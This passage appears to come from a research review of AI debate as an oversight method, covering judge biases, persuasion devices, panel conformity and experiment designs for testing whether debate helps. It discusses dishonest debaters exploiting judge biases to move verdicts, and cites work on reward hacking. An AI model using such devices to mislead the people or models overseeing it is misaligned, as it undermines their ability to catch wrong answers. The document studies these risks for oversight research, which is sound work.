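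Human judges miss things too, as they did in more than a third of the failed debates studied by Michael and colleagues.

### Something else swayed the judge

The judge may also notice the better argument and still vote on other grounds. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, both sides had to pass the rubric before any person saw the debate, and the researchers regenerated those that failed. Although both sides were competent by that standard, rewriting one side's case to exploit a bias moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points.

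Near an even split, that shift corresponds to about 60 rating points. If the same 60 points applied elsewhere, a dishonest debater using these devices would cut the correct side's advantage from 100 points to 40, lowering judge accuracy from 64% to 56%. An advantage of 300 points would fall to 240, lowering accuracy only from 85% to 80%. This suggests that style matters most where the arguments are evenly matched, but it is an extrapolation. Nobody has tested the devices in debates where the correct side has a large advantage, or against an opponent who could respond to them.

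In Carro and colleagues' moral debates, the judge's own leaning toward one answer probably had a larger effect than style, and may explain why the arguments that another model rated higher tended to lose. The judge chose its more common answer 77.7% of the time after hearing a single consultant and about 85% of the time after a debate, perhaps because a debate always includes an argument for the answer the judge already prefers.

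Other judges can also sway a verdict. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, panels of models with assigned beliefs read a debate and then discussed it. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges with the correct belief gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while outvoted judges with the incorrect belief switched to it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that combined different models, the pattern reversed: 11.1% gave up the right answer and 27.8% switched to it. The debates were the same, so the quality of the debaters' arguments can't explain the reversal.

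### When quality does predict accuracy

These cases suggest what has to be true before anyone can infer judge accuracy from the quality of the arguments.

The measure of argument quality has to reflect how much an argument persuades a judge, and it has to come from the judge in question or one that responds in the same way. In the study by Khan and colleagues, for example, the model judge's ratings would have wrongly predicted a difference in human judges' accuracy between two debaters, when people were about equally accurate with both.

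Researchers also need to rate the correct and incorrect sides separately, which requires an answer key. On questions without one, they can only hope that a pattern found on other questions holds. The most promising pattern is that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate judges, since persuasiveness can be measured on any question. But Kenton and colleagues warn that this pattern may not generalise robustly beyond the hidden-story debates where it was clearest.

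Elasky and colleagues propose a more direct check before using debate on a new task: whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. This also requires some problems with known answers, but a few hundred of them may be easier to find than an answer key for the whole task.

Finally, a prediction holds only for debaters like those whose arguments were rated. If one side still has much better arguments to discover, accuracy will change when it finds them. Strategic quality scores can't show how accurate judges are, but low scores on the dishonest side would suggest that high accuracy may not last.

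### A comparison that would show debate helps

Correctly predicting a judge's accuracy doesn't show that debate helps, because the judge might have done as well alone. Kenton and colleagues say it would be strong evidence for debate if judges did significantly better with it than when answering without the source text, and perhaps as well as judges who have the text. Their results didn't meet that standard across their tasks.

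The cleanest test would use the same judges with and without arguments. One group of judges would answer half of the questions after a debate and the other half with the same quotations and amount of time but no arguments. A second group would swap the two halves. Differences between judges and between questions would cancel out.

Asking judges for an answer before and after a debate is simpler. People's accuracy rose between the two answers in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and in the COVID-19 debates of Rahman and colleagues. But a second attempt may help by itself. In the 2022 study, judges under the stricter payment rule improved by 3.4 points between their two answers without reading any arguments. A second attempt is less likely to explain the results of the two newer studies, because both had a consultancy group that also answered twice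 and didn't improve. Still, a consultant misleads the judge half of the time, which could offset a benefit from thinking again.

Such a test would need to be large. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 80% requires about 1,100 independent judgments in each condition, and a rise to 85% requires about 250. Using the same judges in both conditions should reduce these numbers somewhat, but taking several judgments from each person raises them, because those judgments aren't fully independent.

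The other requirement is that each side argues as well as possible. Michael and colleagues warn against relying on debaters already trained to be helpful and honest, because such models might never find the best dishonest strategies, and honest debaters would then never learn to counter them. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their experiments with models trained only to be helpful. Researchers could then train or search separately for each side, always against the strongest opponent found so far, until further training or search stopped raising either side's win rate.

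Researchers should test the judges at several points as the dishonest side improves. If the benefit over judging without arguments remains, debate is working as its supporters hope. If it shrinks, the earlier accuracy depended partly on weak lies. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* comes closest to this test, since it trains both players and includes a condition without a critic. However, its judge is a model, its proposer is free to give the right answer, and its critic has a word limit.

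The experiment should also record how confident judges are. In the human debates of 2023, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. In the 2024 debates that people read as finished transcripts, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Debates that leave judges unsure on hard questions may be more useful than debates that help judges get slightly more answers right but make them certain of their wrong ones.
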